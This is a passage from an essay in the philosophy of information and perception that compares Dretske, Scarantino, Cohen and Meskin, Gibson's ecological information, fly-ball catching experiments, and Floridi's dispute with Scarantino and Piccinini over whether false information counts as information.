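The third reason is the connection with knowledge. Someone who draws a ball without looking from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones cannot know that it is red, even though it very likely is. Dretske defined knowledge as belief caused by information. Suppose a woman's friend has agreed to knock three times, pause, and knock three times again when he arrives. When she hears this pattern, she knows that he has arrived if the pattern causes her belief, but not if any knock would have convinced her, even though she is right.

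The connection with knowledge is the best of the three reasons, but it won't persuade anyone who thinks that information can fall short of knowledge. The other two are easier to resist. Suppes replied in *Probability and information*, a commentary published alongside Dretske's summary, that a conclusion resting on several uncertain premises should be less certain than each of them. He also thought that information usually does decay as it passes from one source to another, and that people allow for this.

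### The knower and the missing certainty

Critics objected early on to the k in the definition. As Piccinini and Scarantino explain, Dretske had promised to bake the "mental cake" from "physical yeast and flour", but k is a state of knowledge, so his definition already included something mental.

Dretske replied that one can get rid of k, what the receiver already knows, by applying the definition repeatedly. That knowledge came from earlier signals, whose information may have depended on still earlier knowledge, and so on back to signals that required none. Scarantino (2015), in *Information as a Probabilistic Difference Maker*, remarks that to his knowledge no one has worked this out in detail. The reply also makes certainty harder to achieve, because a creature that knows nothing can't get by on a hint, as a knowledgeable chess player can, and needs a signal that rules out every alternative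 by itself.

Few real signals do this. Suppes gave the example of a Geiger counter whose click supposedly carries the information that a radioactive source has emitted an alpha particle. In real experiments, counters miss some particles and sometimes click when there are none. On Dretske's definition, a click from such a counter would not carry the information that there was a particle. Suppes thought it absurd to say that these experiments convey no information.

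Dretske had anticipated part of this objection. Any instrument might fail if, say, a spring weakened or a prankster interfered. If every conceivable failure counted, everything would be noise, just as no refrigerator would ever be empty if dust and air molecules counted as contents. He therefore treated some background facts, which he called channel conditions, as fixed and calculated the probabilities on that basis, much as engineers do when they rate an instrument. But this only deals with remote possibilities. Scarantino points out that children ring doorbells and run away often enough that a ring does not guarantee a visitor.

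Consider a building in which a fire breaks out on 1% of nights. The alarm sounds on 95% of the nights with a fire, and on 5% of the others because somebody has burnt some toast. In 10,000 nights there are 100 fires, which set off 95 alarms, and 9,900 nights without a fire, which have 495 alarms between them. The probability that there is a fire when the alarm sounds is therefore:

P(fire | alarm) = 95 / (95 + 495) ≈ 0.16

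Burnt toast causes most of the alarms, so it would be unreasonable to treat its absence as a channel condition. On Dretske's definition, the alarm therefore does not carry the information that there is a fire. Silence does not carry the information that there is no fire either, although it makes this 99.95% probable. For a caretaker who already knew that nobody had burnt any toast, the alarm would carry the information that there is a fire, because it would then make a fire certain.

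### Laws and counterfactuals

Scarantino finds a second definition in Dretske's book that replaces the probability with a law. A signal carries the information that s is F if a law of nature or logic guarantees that s is F whenever the signal occurs. This definition removes k but makes the demand for certainty even stricter. Piccinini and Scarantino observe in *Computation and information* that no law of nature guarantees that there would have been no smoke without a fire. Smoke would therefore carry no information about fire, although smoke is the standard example of natural information. Dretske later accepted any correlation that persists for a reason, whether or not the reason is a law, but the correlation still had to be perfect, so the alarm fails this version as well as the one based on laws.

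The philosophers Jonathan Cohen and Aaron Meskin proposed a different repair in 2006, without mentioning laws or anyone's knowledge. On their account, one event carries information about another if both occur and the first would not have occurred without the second. They also require that the second event could have failed to happen, since otherwise every signal would carry information about every necessary truth.

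This account separates the alarms into two groups. When there is a fire and no burnt toast, the alarm would not have sounded without the fire, so it carries the information that there is a fire, but an alarm set off by toast does not. The difference is real, but the caretaker hears the same sound in both cases and cannot tell them apart. If he gets out of bed every time, the account does not explain why. The result is also less clear if the false alarms are random and have no cause such as toast. Without the fire, the alarm would probably have stayed silent, but it might not have.

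In 2008 Scarantino argued that the counterfactual account also misses genuine cases of information. Suppose a peanut is under one of four shells, and a person who has found the first two empty lifts the third and finds it empty too. She now knows that the peanut is under the fourth. But if it had not been there, it might have been under the first, and the third shell would still have been empty. A defender could hold fixed that the first two shells are empty, but the obvious reason to do so is that the person has already looked under them, which seems to bring her knowledge back into the account.

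### Raising the probability

Scarantino gives up certainty altogether. On his account, a signal r carries natural information about s being F, relative to background data d, if it changes the probability:

P(s is F | r and d) ≠ P(s is F | d)

The background data are a set of propositions that someone may or may not know. To measure the information about a particular outcome, he compares the probabilities before and after the signal:

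information = log₂ [P(s is F | r and d) / P(s is F | d)]

The alarm raises the probability of a fire from 1% to 16%, a change of about 4 bits. It lowers the probability that there is no fire from 99% to 84%, a change of −0.24 bits. Scarantino includes both the change and the final probability in a signal's content, and the caretaker needs both, because the alarm is strong evidence for a fire but the odds are still about five to one that there isn't one. Averaging the change in bits over every combination of fire and alarm, weighted by how often each occurs, gives Shannon's mutual information, which here is only 0.04 bits. The average is small because most nights are quiet, and it doesn't show how much one alarm should worry the caretaker.

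| Account | What it requires | Alarm with a fire | Alarm from burnt toast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dretske's definition | The alarm and k together make a fire certain | Does not carry the information that there is a fire | Does not carry it |
| Lawful correlation | A law guarantees a fire whenever the alarm sounds | Does not carry it | Does not carry it |
| Cohen and Meskin | Both events occur, and there would have been no alarm without the fire | Carries it, if nothing else would have set off the alarm | Does not carry it |
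| Scarantino | The alarm changes the probability of a fire, relative to background data | Carries information about fire | Carries the same information about fire |

Stegmann, in *Prospects for probabilistic theories of natural information*, distinguishes between a signal raising the probability of an event and the two occurring together. An alarm that sounded on 95% of nights whether or not there was a fire would accompany most fires but carry no information about them. Animals are sensitive to this difference. As Scarantino notes, the psychologist Robert Rescorla showed that conditioning depends on whether a tone makes a shock more likely, not just on whether the two occur together. If the shock is equally likely with and without the tone, the tone provides no information about it.

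This is good evidence that probability-raising matters to animals, but it does not prove that scientists mean probability-raising whenever they say "information". Stegmann treats these as separate questions and thinks probabilistic theories do better on the first.

In her recent work, the philosopher Ruth Millikan sets a stricter condition, that a signal is a natural sign of something only if that thing actually occurs. Scarantino replies with an imaginary rat that hears a bell and then gets a shock, except in one trial in a thousand, when it gets sugar instead. On that trial the rat still freezes when the bell rings. By Millikan's standard, the bell was a sign of sugar that time, but the bell's connection with shocks explains why the rat froze. If the concept of natural information is meant to explain behaviour, Scarantino's account seems better here.

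One drawback of his account is that it gives up the xerox principle. Suppose a lamp in the caretaker's office copies the alarm, but lights on only 95% of the nights when the alarm sounds and on 5% of the others. The probability of a fire is 16% given the alarm, 9% given the lamp, and 6% given a second lamp that copies the first with the same error rates. Suppes expected this decay. In other cases, the support can disappear entirely. If a die shows 3, 4 or 5, it is more likely than usual to show more than 3. A die that shows 3 certainly shows 3, 4 or 5, but it has no chance of showing more than 3.

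The other drawback is that information is again relative to something besides the signal and the world. If fires broke out on half of all nights, the same alarm would make a fire 95% probable. In Millikan's biological example, bacteria in the northern hemisphere swim towards magnetic north, which takes them down to the low-oxygen water they need. In the southern hemisphere, magnetic north leads upwards, so the correlation between north and low oxygen depends on which stretch of ocean one considers. Scarantino recommends using the data available to the organism whose behaviour one wants to explain, so the organism's situation helps to determine which correlations count. He says that information is still objective once the data are fixed, just as a car's speed is objective relative to an observer. But he openly abandons Dretske's hope of reducing knowledge to a relation that does not depend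 on minds.

### Too many links

Even on Dretske's strict definition, a signal carries many pieces of information. A signal that carries the information that a shape is a square also carries the information that the shape is a rectangle and that it is not a circle. Dretske considered this harmless, and it mostly is for his definition of knowledge.

The problem grows if a signal carries information about anything whose probability it raises. The alarm then carries information about fire, but also about smoke, burnt toast and a fire engine in the street. Scarantino even accepts accidental correlations. If all the coins in a man's pocket happen to be silver, someone who knows this gets information about a coin's metal by learning that it came from his pocket. Such a correlation does not support predictions about coins added later, because putting a copper coin in the pocket would not turn it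 into silver. Scarantino therefore distinguishes carrying information from carrying it reliably. But even reliable correlations are everywhere, so natural information, like Shannon's, does not separate minds from tree rings or car factories.

It also does not single out what a brain state is about. Suppose a nerve cell fires more when a duck is in view. It also fires more when a duck-shaped patch of light falls on the retina, and when cells earlier in the visual system respond to that light. These correlations are often stronger than the one with ducks, because there are fewer steps at which something can go wrong. If the cell's activity were about whatever it correlated with most strongly, it would tend to be about the retina rather than the duck. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, argue that recent informational theories pick out the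 wrong link in the causal chain in this way because they rely exclusively on information.

Dretske could exclude some unwanted links when two properties occurred together only by coincidence. If all the balls in a room happen to be plastic, a brain state may depend on a ball being round without depending on it being plastic. He could not separate the properties this way when a law connects them. Any signal that carries the information that a glass contains water also carries the information that it contains oxygen atoms, yet learning the word "water" does not give a child the concept of oxygen. To determine which concept the child had acquired, Dretske had to consider which features of the signals the child had learned to respond to.

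### Does anything flow?

In these theories, signals carry information and channels transmit it. Manzotti (2025), in *A Deflationary Account of Information in Terms of Probability*, argues that nothing is carried or transmitted, because there are voltages in a wire and molecules between nerve cells but no further ingredient called information.

In one of his arguments, Manzotti supposes he has agreed with Jane that if he leaves anything on his desk, he will not be home for dinner. If both outcomes are equally likely, an empty desk conveys 1 bit of information. If they had instead agreed on four equally likely signals (nothing, a yellow hat, a sweatshirt or a mug), the same empty desk would convey 2 bits. No instrument could detect the difference by examining the desk. Manzotti concludes that people calculate information from assumptions about what else might have happened, whereas they can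 measure a physical quantity such as mass through its effects.

Manzotti's other causal argument starts from the assumption that whatever exists has effects. A full physical description of the smoke, the circuit and the sound already explains why the caretaker wakes up, so information would be a redundant second cause. He is content for scientists to keep using the term, and regards information as a convenient abstraction, like a centre of mass. He thinks that saying information flows should mean that something can now be found out in a new place. On this reading, the lamp allows someone in the office to learn about fires without hearing the alarm, and only a current has to travel along the cable.

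The desk example is a good argument against treating information as a substance, but it is less effective against Dretske, who treated information as a relation. A town's distance from Paris is a fact, even though it is not an ingredient of the town and no one could discover it by examining the town alone. Dretske agreed that in the case of the friend at the door, the physical pattern of knocks causes the belief. He thought it becomes useful to speak of information when many different physical signals have the same result. A driver may see the fuel gauge from any angle and in any light, and these patterns of light may have nothing in common except that they all indicate an almost empty tank.

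Manzotti could accept this as a useful description and still deny that it identifies an extra cause. That position seems right. It is compatible with the claim that information helps to explain cognition, but it makes the claim that cognition consists in information processing harder to take literally if information is supposed to be something beyond the physical events.

Manzotti also doubts that objective probabilities exist, and their absence would undermine any account that needs them. He accepts, though, that people can count events, and 95 of the 590 alarms coincided with fires no matter who counts them. But counting doesn't determine which nights or which stretch of ocean to include. Scarantino prefers to treat probabilities as the degrees of belief that the evidence supports. Like Manzotti, he therefore makes the amount of information depend on what one assumes or knows about the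 alternatives.

### Why a correlation cannot be mistaken

Dretske ruled out false information by definition. If a signal makes it certain that there is a fire, then there is a fire. He compared false information to a decoy duck, which is not a kind of duck. Cohen and Meskin's account also rules out false information, because it requires that both the signal and the event it carries information about actually occur.

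Scarantino's account does not make a false alarm an error either, although it allows an alarm set off by burnt toast to carry information about fire. *Information in Explaining Cognition* (2022) describes the content of natural information, on such accounts, as how much more or less likely a possibility becomes, rather than as a fact. The alarm raises the probability of a fire to 16%, relative to what the caretaker already knew. That is true on all 590 nights when it sounds, including the 495 without a fire. If the caretaker shouts that the building is on fire on a night without one, he is mistaken, but the correlation between alarms and fires has not changed.

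People call it a false alarm when there is no fire because someone installed the alarm to detect fires, and the frequencies alone do not include that purpose. If an error were a signal that occurs without what usually accompanies it, the 95 genuine alarms would be the errors, because this alarm usually sounds when there is no fire. If the alarm instead indicated what is always present when it sounds, which is either a fire or burnt toast, it would never be wrong.

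The same difficulty arises for the brain. *Information in Explaining Cognition* notes that researchers can ask whether a nerve cell is sensitive to vertical lines without claiming that it represents them. If the cell sometimes fires when there is no vertical line, its correlation with such lines is weaker, but that alone does not make the firing a mistake. But perceptions and beliefs can be mistaken. Dretske's explanation was that a brain state acquires the role of carrying certain information during learning, and a particular instance of that state may then fail to carry it.

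## Gibson's ecological information

Dretske needed a history of learning to explain how a brain state could be about anything in particular. The American psychologist James Gibson focused instead on the animal's environment. He argued that an animal's surroundings structure the light, sound and pressure that reach it, and that the animal can often act on this structure without using it to build a model of the world. This structure is ecological information. Gibson held that animals pick it up rather than process it, so he kept the word "information" while apparently rejecting the information-processing thesis.

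### Structure in the light

Most theories of vision assume that the image in the eye contains too little information to specify the scene. *Optic Flow* (2021) quotes the psychologist Richard Gregory, who in 1966 contrasted the "tiny distorted upside-down images in the eyes" with the solid objects people see. A flat image leaves out depth, so countless scenes could have produced it, and many vision scientists conclude that the brain uses prior knowledge to infer the likeliest one. In *Information Is Where You Find It*, Warren (2021) repeats Gibson's complaint that this is circular, because an animal would have to know about the world before it could see any of it. One could answer that evolution built the knowledge in, but Warren doubts that vision could have got started at all if its input were as ambiguous as the textbooks claim.

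Gibson looked for information in how the view changes as the observer moves. During the Second World War he and his colleagues mounted a camera in the nose of an aeroplane and traced how the view changed as the plane glided in to land. Everything in view streams outward from the point the plane is heading for. This pattern of change reveals the heading, which no single frame shows. Animals use such patterns. When researchers flew honeybees down a striped corridor and moved the stripes on one wall, the bees shifted away from the wall that streamed past faster, until both walls appeared to pass at the same speed. People walking on a treadmill through a virtual hallway did the same.

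Gibson said that light carries information, but he meant only that some of its patterns correspond to facts about the surroundings. The patterns "will not, of course, replicate but only specify such facts", he wrote in a passage reprinted in *J. J. Gibson's "Ground Theory of Space Perception"*. Warren defines ecological information more exactly, as patterns of stimulation over space and time that are specific to properties of the environment that matter for behaviour, given the laws and regularities of the animal's niche. A pattern is specific to a property if it occurs only when the property is there. Ecological information is therefore a kind of natural information nearly as strict as Dretske's, except that the pattern has to guarantee the property only where the animal lives.

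### Two seconds to contact

Suppose an object of width W is at a distance D and comes straight towards an observer at speed v. For small angles, measured in radians:

angle it takes up ≈ W / D

rate at which the angle grows ≈ W × v / D²

angle ÷ rate of growth ≈ D / v = time to contact

An object 0.2 m wide, 10 m away and approaching at 5 m/s takes up about 0.02 radians of an observer's visual field, and this angle grows by about 0.01 radians per second. Dividing the angle by its growth rate gives 2 seconds, the time until the object arrives. An object ten times as wide, ten times as far away and ten times as fast would produce the same angle and growth rate. An observer with only these two values could not tell the objects apart, but would have 2 seconds to avoid either.

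The ratio gives the right answer only if the object approaches at a steady speed and keeps its size. An inflating balloon also expands in the field of view without getting closer.

de Carvalho and Rolla (2020), in *An Enactive-Ecological Approach to Information and Uncertainty*, use time to contact to explain what "pick-up" means. A theorist who thinks of perception as calculation would expect the observer to estimate distance and speed and divide one by the other. On the ecological account, the observer responds to the expansion itself. This is less mysterious than it sounds. A mechanical speedometer responds to how fast a shaft turns, without measuring a distance and a time and then dividing. The comparison shows that a mechanism can be sensitive to a ratio without calculating it in stages, though not that the brain contains such a mechanism.

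### Gaps and a false floor

Gibson's most disputed claim was that light can specify affordances, the possibilities for action that surroundings offer to a particular animal. For example, a cat can walk through a fence gap that is too narrow for a cow. Warren and Suzanne Whang asked small and large adults to walk through gaps of various widths. Large people began to turn their shoulders at wider gaps than small people did, but both groups began at about 1.3 times their own shoulder width. When people judged by eye from 5 m away whether they could walk straight through, both groups put the limit at 1.16 times their shoulder width.

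It seems that such a judgement must combine the width of the gap with knowledge of one's own body. Warren's alternative is that the light already relates the gap to the observer's eye height:

gap width / eye height = 2 tan β / tan α

Here α is the angle from the horizon down to the foot of the gap, and β is half the angle that the gap spans from side to side. Shoulder width is about a quarter of eye height, so 1.16 shoulder widths is about 0.29 eye heights. For someone whose eyes are 1.6 m above the ground, that is a gap of 46 cm, at any distance.

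Warren and Whang tested this by secretly raising the floor on the far side of the viewing screen. The foot of the gap then appeared closer to the horizon, which made α smaller and the specified gap wider. Observers accepted narrower gaps, with the boundary at 0.29 of the effective eye height, compared with 0.28 on the ordinary floor. This is good evidence for the variable, because neither the gap nor the observer's body had changed. But the observers must also have learned how the ratio relates to their own shoulders. Warren calls this calibration, and something in the observer has to retain it.

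### Running to catch a ball

Catching a fly ball became the test case for the whole approach, and the psychologist Robert Epstein later used it to argue that brains do not process information at all. On one account, the fielder uses the early part of the flight to predict where the ball will land and runs there. The main alternative goes back to Seville Chapman, who in 1968 analysed what a fielder sees. Let α now be the angle at which the fielder looks up at the ball. If the ball is going to come down exactly where he is standing, then, ignoring air resistance,

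tan α = g × t / (2v)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, t is the time since launch and v is the ball's horizontal speed. The tangent therefore rises at a constant rate. The table gives the figures for a stationary fielder 45 m from the launch and a ball that stays in the air for 3 seconds.

| Where the ball lands | Rise in tan α in the first second | Rise in the next second |
|---|---|---|
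| 5 m in front of the fielder | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| At the fielder | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 5 m behind the fielder | 0.35 | 0.49 |

The fielder should run forwards if the ball's rise in his view slows down, and backwards if it speeds up. If he adjusts his speed to keep the rise steady, he will meet the ball without ever knowing where it would land. Researchers call this strategy optical acceleration cancellation.

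McLeod and Dienes (1996), in *Do Fielders Know Where to Go to Catch the Ball*, filmed six skilled catchers, each facing about 50 balls from a machine 45 m away. The balls came at 20 to 25 m/s, so some fell short and others went over the catcher's head. The fielders' running speeds varied a great deal from catch to catch, but they kept the acceleration of tan α close to zero, where α is the ball's angle of elevation as seen by the fielder. The acceleration differed reliably from zero in only three of a sample of 42 successful catches. The fielders were also still moving when they caught the ball, unless they had only a metre or two to run. The machine then sent up higher balls that landed in about the same place but took 4 seconds instead of 3. The fielder ran more slowly for these and arrived with the ball, although a fielder who knew the landing point could have run there and waited.

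This result suggests that fielders do not know where the ball will land, but McLeod and Dienes cautioned that fielders might know and not use the knowledge. The films also did not show how the nervous system keeps the acceleration at zero. This gap matters because people are not very sensitive to visual acceleration.

Ordinary flights are a poor test, since both accounts predict successful catches along similar paths. In 2009 Fink, Foo and Warren used virtual reality to alter the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight, creating physically impossible trajectories. Twelve university players, eight from baseball and four from softball, tried to catch the balls. Their movements fitted optical acceleration cancellation, but not trajectory prediction or a rival optical theory in which the fielder keeps the ball's image moving in a straight line. Warren concluded in a Brown University news release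 (2010) that fielders "don't have to do a lot of heavy computation in their heads".

More recent work has revived prediction in a different form. In *The predictive outfielder*, Aguado and López-Moliner (2025) used virtual reality to vary gravity and ball size by 10% in either direction. They gave 12 people 900 trials each and analysed the data from 11. The ball started 40 m away and came down 3 m from the participant's starting point. It vanished after 90% of its flight, and participants pressed a button when they thought it had returned to eye height.

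In their model, the runner continually updates an estimate of the time left. At launch it is:

time left = 2 × ball size × rate of rise / (g × angular size)

The runner can get the rate of rise and the angular size from the light, but needs another source for g and the size of the ball. Someone who assumed normal gravity when it was 10% stronger would overestimate the time by 10%. Participants overestimated the time when gravity was stronger, though by less than that, and underestimated it for larger balls. Gravity also changed the paths they ran, and the optical rule could not reproduce this effect even with extra adjustable parameters. The best fit for the paths gave normal gravity a weight of only 0.19 and the simulated gravity 0.81. After the ball vanished, the timing errors suggested a weight of about one half.

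These results conflict less than they seem to. Fink and colleagues found evidence against the idea that a fielder predicts the landing spot once and then runs to it, but the runner in the 2025 model keeps watching the ball and revising the prediction. With normal gravity, the model's paths are almost indistinguishable from those the optical rule produces. Most of the 2025 evidence for stored knowledge comes from the button presses, made when the ball was no longer visible, and participants never had to catch anything. Still, gravity had some effect on their paths while the ball was visible, which the optical rule does not explain.

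Delay is also a problem for purely optical guidance. In *If it looks like online control, it is probably model-based control*, Straub and Rothkopf (2024) simulated people walking to intercept a target on the ground. A walker that responded only to current input took the same average paths as one that used an internal model. With delays of 100 or 200 milliseconds and realistic noise, the model-based walker still succeeded at least 75% of the time, while the other began to fail after small increases in noise. These are simulations, and a rule with some memory of recent input might do better than the one they tested. But they show that a match with average paths, which is much of the evidence for optical guidance, cannot rule out an internal model. *Predictive and Reactive Control During Interception* (2026) treats both prediction and continuous feedback as necessary, and the evidence points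 to the same conclusion.

The optical rule also leaves out one of Gibson's own concerns, the perception of affordances. A fielder can use the rule to reach a ball, but not to judge whether he can get there in time. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, concluded that people do not judge this affordance by cancelling optical acceleration.

### Does pick-up hide an inference?

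In 1981 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn published a critique, *How Direct Is Visual Perception?* They argued that Gibson's claims are empty unless he limits what light can specify and what animals can pick up, because otherwise the theory can explain any success. For example, Gibson could say that an art expert recognises a Leonardo simply by picking up the property of being by Leonardo.

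They also argued that the obvious way of setting limits brings inference back. Eyes respond to light. If light carries information about a table only because the two are correlated, then detecting a pattern in the light is different from perceiving a table. To get from the pattern to the table, they said, the perceiver has to use the correlation to infer what the world is like from what the light is like. They thought the result must also be a representation, since people see things *as* tables or as obstacles.

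Michael Turvey, Robert Shaw, Edward Reed and William Mace replied the same year that laws supply the limits, because a pattern specifies a property only if a law connects them in the animal's niche. De Carvalho and Rolla give the example of a kind of electric field that varies with the rhythm of breathing and specifies something edible to a shark. No comparable law connects patterns of light with a painting's being by Leonardo. As for inference, an animal can respond to a lawful connection without having beliefs about it. Warren says that a fish can swim without knowing hydrodynamics, because its body and reflexes only have to suit the water. He adds that scientists speak metaphorically when they call the tuning of nerve cells "knowledge" and its effects "inference".

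The reply about limits works for particular cases. Warren and Whang named a variable and changed it with a false floor, so their experiment could have shown them to be wrong. The reply works less well for Gibson's general hypothesis, which Warren states as the claim that each property animals can perceive has some variable, however complex, that specifies it. If nobody finds the variable for a property, a supporter can always say that nobody has looked hard enough.

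The dispute about inference is harder to settle. An African electric fish senses objects by how they distort the electric field around its body. The steepness of the distortion's edge on its skin, divided by the distortion's peak, indicates distance for objects of almost any size, shape or material. However, a perfect metal sphere at 3 cm gives the same ratio as a cube at 4.5 cm, and the fish misjudge its distance accordingly. Fodor and Pylyshyn could say that the fish assumes there are no metal spheres. Warren says that such spheres are rare in its niche, and on his view the fish need not represent this fact. Both descriptions predict the same mistake. To favour the first, we would want evidence that the fish can revise the supposed assumption or use it for something else. Evidence from people who rely more on normal gravity after a ball disappears comes closer to that standard, because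 the light no longer contains information about the ball for them to pick up.

### Information about and information for

Ecological psychologists have also had to answer critics who agree with them that perception does not require representations. Many of these critics are enactivists, who hold that cognition is an organism's active exploration of its surroundings. Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, who deny that correlations amount to content, suspect that the phrase "information pick-up" tacitly implies content, since there would have to be something to pick up and pass on.

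De Carvalho and Rolla reply that specification is just lawful covariation, which Hutto and Myin accept, and that a pattern is information about a surface only because an animal can detect and use it, so information *for* the animal comes first. *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint* (2020) makes a similar defence, quoting Reed's claim that ecological information "cannot be transmitted" because it is already all around the animal. On this reading the dispute is largely about wording, and Gibson himself distinguished the link between a natural stimulus and its source from the link between a word and what it refers to.

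A more substantial disagreement is over how reliable the link must be. Jelle Bruineberg, Anthony Chemero and Erik Rietveld accept a merely probable link, such as the one between smoke and fire, as enough for ecological information. An animal could then pick up information about a fire that was not there. De Carvalho and Rolla reject this because they think it would bring back something between the perceiver and the world. They say instead that smoke may specify fire in one environment but not everywhere, and that misperception is a failure to pick up information.

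They support their view with an experiment by David Jacobs and colleagues, in which people watched simulated collisions and judged which ball was heavier. The ratio of the balls' changes in speed gives the ratio of their masses in every collision, whereas their speeds after impact are a good guide only in some sets of collisions. After 148 training trials with feedback, people who had started with a less dependable cue still used it if it worked for the set they were shown, and otherwise moved towards using the ratio of speed changes.

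This is good evidence that practice tunes people to useful patterns, but it is little support for requiring a strict guarantee. A cue that happens to work for a set of collisions chosen by an experimenter looks like an ordinary correlation. If it counts as specifying mass "locally", then almost any useful correlation will count once someone defines the environment narrowly enough. Deciding what counts as a niche therefore poses the same problem here as deciding which stretch of ocean to include posed for probabilistic accounts of natural information.

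### How much of the thesis Gibson rejects

Gibson rejected the idea that the senses deliver poor signals which the brain must decode and enrich with stored knowledge. If that is what the information-processing thesis means, he denied it for perception. The experiments with gaps and fly balls show that people often need less decoding than earlier theories assumed. However, the experiments with altered gravity and vanishing balls suggest that Gibson underestimated how much decoding people sometimes need.

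The thesis that Palmer and Kimchi described is much weaker. It requires an input, an operation and an output, which break down into simpler steps that take time and have a physical basis. A fielder who speeds up when tan α accelerates fits this description, because his nervous system responds to the light and, through a series of stages, changes how fast he runs. An ecological psychologist who objects to calling this processing is objecting to the word and to what people usually infer from it. Gibson rejected one theory of what happens between the eye and the legs, and he gave "information" a new meaning.

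Gibson's theory is also about perceiving and acting on what is present. A shopper trying to remember whether eggs were on the list she left at home has no light from the list to guide her. She may also misremember, and a theory that treats every error as a failure to pick up information does little to explain what she then thinks is on the list.

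## Information that can be false

Suppose the shopper who left her list at home remembers eggs on it, buys some, and then finds that the list didn't include eggs. To explain the purchase, a psychologist needs a state in the shopper that was about the list but wrong. Natural information can't provide one, because a correlation between her memory and the list can be weak but not mistaken. The psychologist needs non-natural information, which can be false. The term goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice.

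### Spots and bells

Grice's *Meaning* (1957) compares a doctor's remark that a patient's spots mean measles with a passenger's remark that three rings of the bell on a bus mean the bus is full. The doctor can't add that the patient doesn't have measles without taking back the first remark, but the passenger can add that the conductor has made a mistake and there are plenty of seats, because three rings still mean "full". Grice called the first kind of meaning natural and the second non-natural. What the rings mean can also be put in quotation marks, while what the spots mean can't. And if the rings mean that the bus is full, then somebody meant that by them, or should have, whereas nobody means anything by the spots.

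Grice then proposed that, roughly, a person non-naturally means something by an utterance if she intends it to produce an effect in an audience, such as a belief, by getting the audience to recognise that intention. If someone shows Mr X a photograph of Mr Y being too familiar with Mrs X, the photograph will make Mr X suspicious whatever he thinks that person intends, just as it would if he had found it by accident. A drawing of the scene will make him suspicious only if he takes it as an attempt to tell him something, so Grice held that the drawing has non-natural meaning and the photograph does not.

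This analysis is of little use for brains. A brain area does not intend anything, and an intention already has content, so intentions can't explain how brain states get their content. Piccinini and Scarantino borrow only the distinction, and they equate carrying non-natural information with representing.

### Where psychologists need error

Illusions are the clearest case. *Information in Explaining Cognition* gives the example of a person who mistakes a gradual change in a surface's colour for a change in the light falling on it. If she then moves a lamp to get rid of the apparent shadow, the explanation is that her visual system represented a shadow. Since there was no shadow, that state could not carry information about one in the natural sense. In a hallucination, there may not even be a surface.

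Memory researchers often use false information in their experiments. Scarantino and Piccinini (2010), in *Information without Truth*, quote a study of ageing which found that older adults were more likely than young ones to believe false information. The false statements also biased their later ratings, in a direction that depended on whether the statements were favourable. Neither result makes sense unless the participants processed the false statements, in the sense that they took them in, kept them, and used them.

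An account of planning must allow for error for a similar reason. A driver whose map still shows a collapsed bridge will plan a route over it. Plans also contain instructions, such as "Buckle up," which are neither true nor false. In a computer, the same string of digits can serve as data at one moment and as an instruction at another. Scarantino and Piccinini count instructions as information, and they argue that if instructions and true data both carry information, there is little reason to deny that false data does too.

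### The dispute over the word

In *Is Semantic Information Meaningful Data?*, Floridi (2005) denies that false information is information. Many writers on information systems define information as meaningful data. Floridi adds that the data must be truthful, and he regards untruthful data as pseudo-information. Dretske had made a narrower claim when he compared false information to decoy ducks, which are not ducks. According to Scarantino and Piccinini, he was speaking of one central sense of the word "information" and was willing to admit that it had others.

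Floridi's first positive argument is a grammatical test of whether a phrase can be split into two claims. A male constable is male and is a constable, but "false constable" can't be split this way, because a false constable isn't a constable. "The earth has two moons" is a false proposition, and that phrase can be split, since the sentence is false and is a proposition. But Floridi says it would be a mistake to call the sentence information about the earth's moons that is also false, so "false information" behaves like "false constable". Scarantino and Piccinini reply that the test gives this result only to someone who already believes that falsehoods are not information. They accept that the sentence is both information and false.

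Floridi's second argument is about how information can be lost. Burning a chemistry manuscript destroys the information in it. Floridi thinks the information is also lost if someone inserts "not" into every true sentence, so that "water is H₂O" becomes "water is not H₂O". This would be impossible if the new sentences carried as much information as the old ones. Scarantino and Piccinini reply that the amount of information may well be unchanged, but that people who worry about losing information seldom worry about the amount. Replacing every truth in the manuscript with an equally informative truth about biology would also preserve the amount, but the chemist would still have lost what she wanted. The negated manuscript has lost its original content, and its new content is less useful to anyone seeking knowledge.

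Floridi also considers nine reasons for counting falsehoods as information and rejects them all. In his example, exactly two guests are coming to dinner, one of them a vegetarian, but the host believes that three are coming, one of them a vegetarian. Floridi agrees that this belief contains some information, but counts only the true part about the vegetarian. That seems reasonable for a theory of knowledge. But the false part explains why the host set out a plate for a third guest, which a psychologist may want to know.

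The two sides disagree less than they seem to. The Informational Turn's *False Information*, a reply defending the view that information must be true, grants that truth plays no part in how most people handle information. It compares the dispute to one about tomatoes, which botanists class as fruit but supermarkets put beside the salad. Floridi himself uses "semantic content" for meaningful data that may be false. A psychologist who accepted his definition of information could say that cognition is the processing of semantic content without having to change any theory of memory.

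Scarantino and Piccinini nonetheless have the better case about cognitive science. They point out that, on Floridi's usage, most cognitive scientists would be studying the processing of misinformation as well as information without realising it. His usage is also impractical, because the shopper may recall eggs in exactly the same way whether or not eggs are on her list. If her memory counted as information only when they were, the same mental state would be classified differently depending on what is written on the list.

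### Too informative to be true

If falsehoods are information, one can ask how much of it they contain, and the best-known answer has an odd consequence. Carnap and Bar-Hillel (1952), in *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information*, wanted a measure of what a sentence says, which Shannon had deliberately left out. They imagined a census of three people, A, B and C, that records only whether each is male or female and young or old. There are four possibilities for each person and so 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 for the community. The content of a sentence is the set of possibilities it rules out. With p(s) as the probability of the sentence before any evidence, they defined two measures of the amount:

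cont(s) = 1 − p(s)

inf(s) = log₂ (1 / p(s))

The second has the same form as Shannon's surprisal, but it uses the probability that the sentence is true, whereas Shannon's uses the probability that someone sends it. In the table, all 64 possibilities are equally likely.

| Sentence | Possibilities ruled out | cont | inf |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is male or A is not male | 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| A is female | 32 | 0.50 | 1 bit |
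| A is male and young, and B is female and young | 60 | 0.94 | 4 bits |
| A complete description of all three | 63 | 0.98 | 6 bits |
| A is male and A is not male | 64 | 1 | infinite |

The last row is a problem because a contradiction rules out every possibility, so it counts as the most informative sentence of all. Carnap and Bar-Hillel accepted this result and called a contradiction "too informative to be true". They did not mean information to imply truth.

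Floridi, in *Outline of a Theory of Strongly Semantic Information*, called this the Bar-Hillel–Carnap paradox and blamed it on leaving truth out of the measure. He proposed measuring how far a sentence is from the actual situation:

informativeness = 1 − (distance)²

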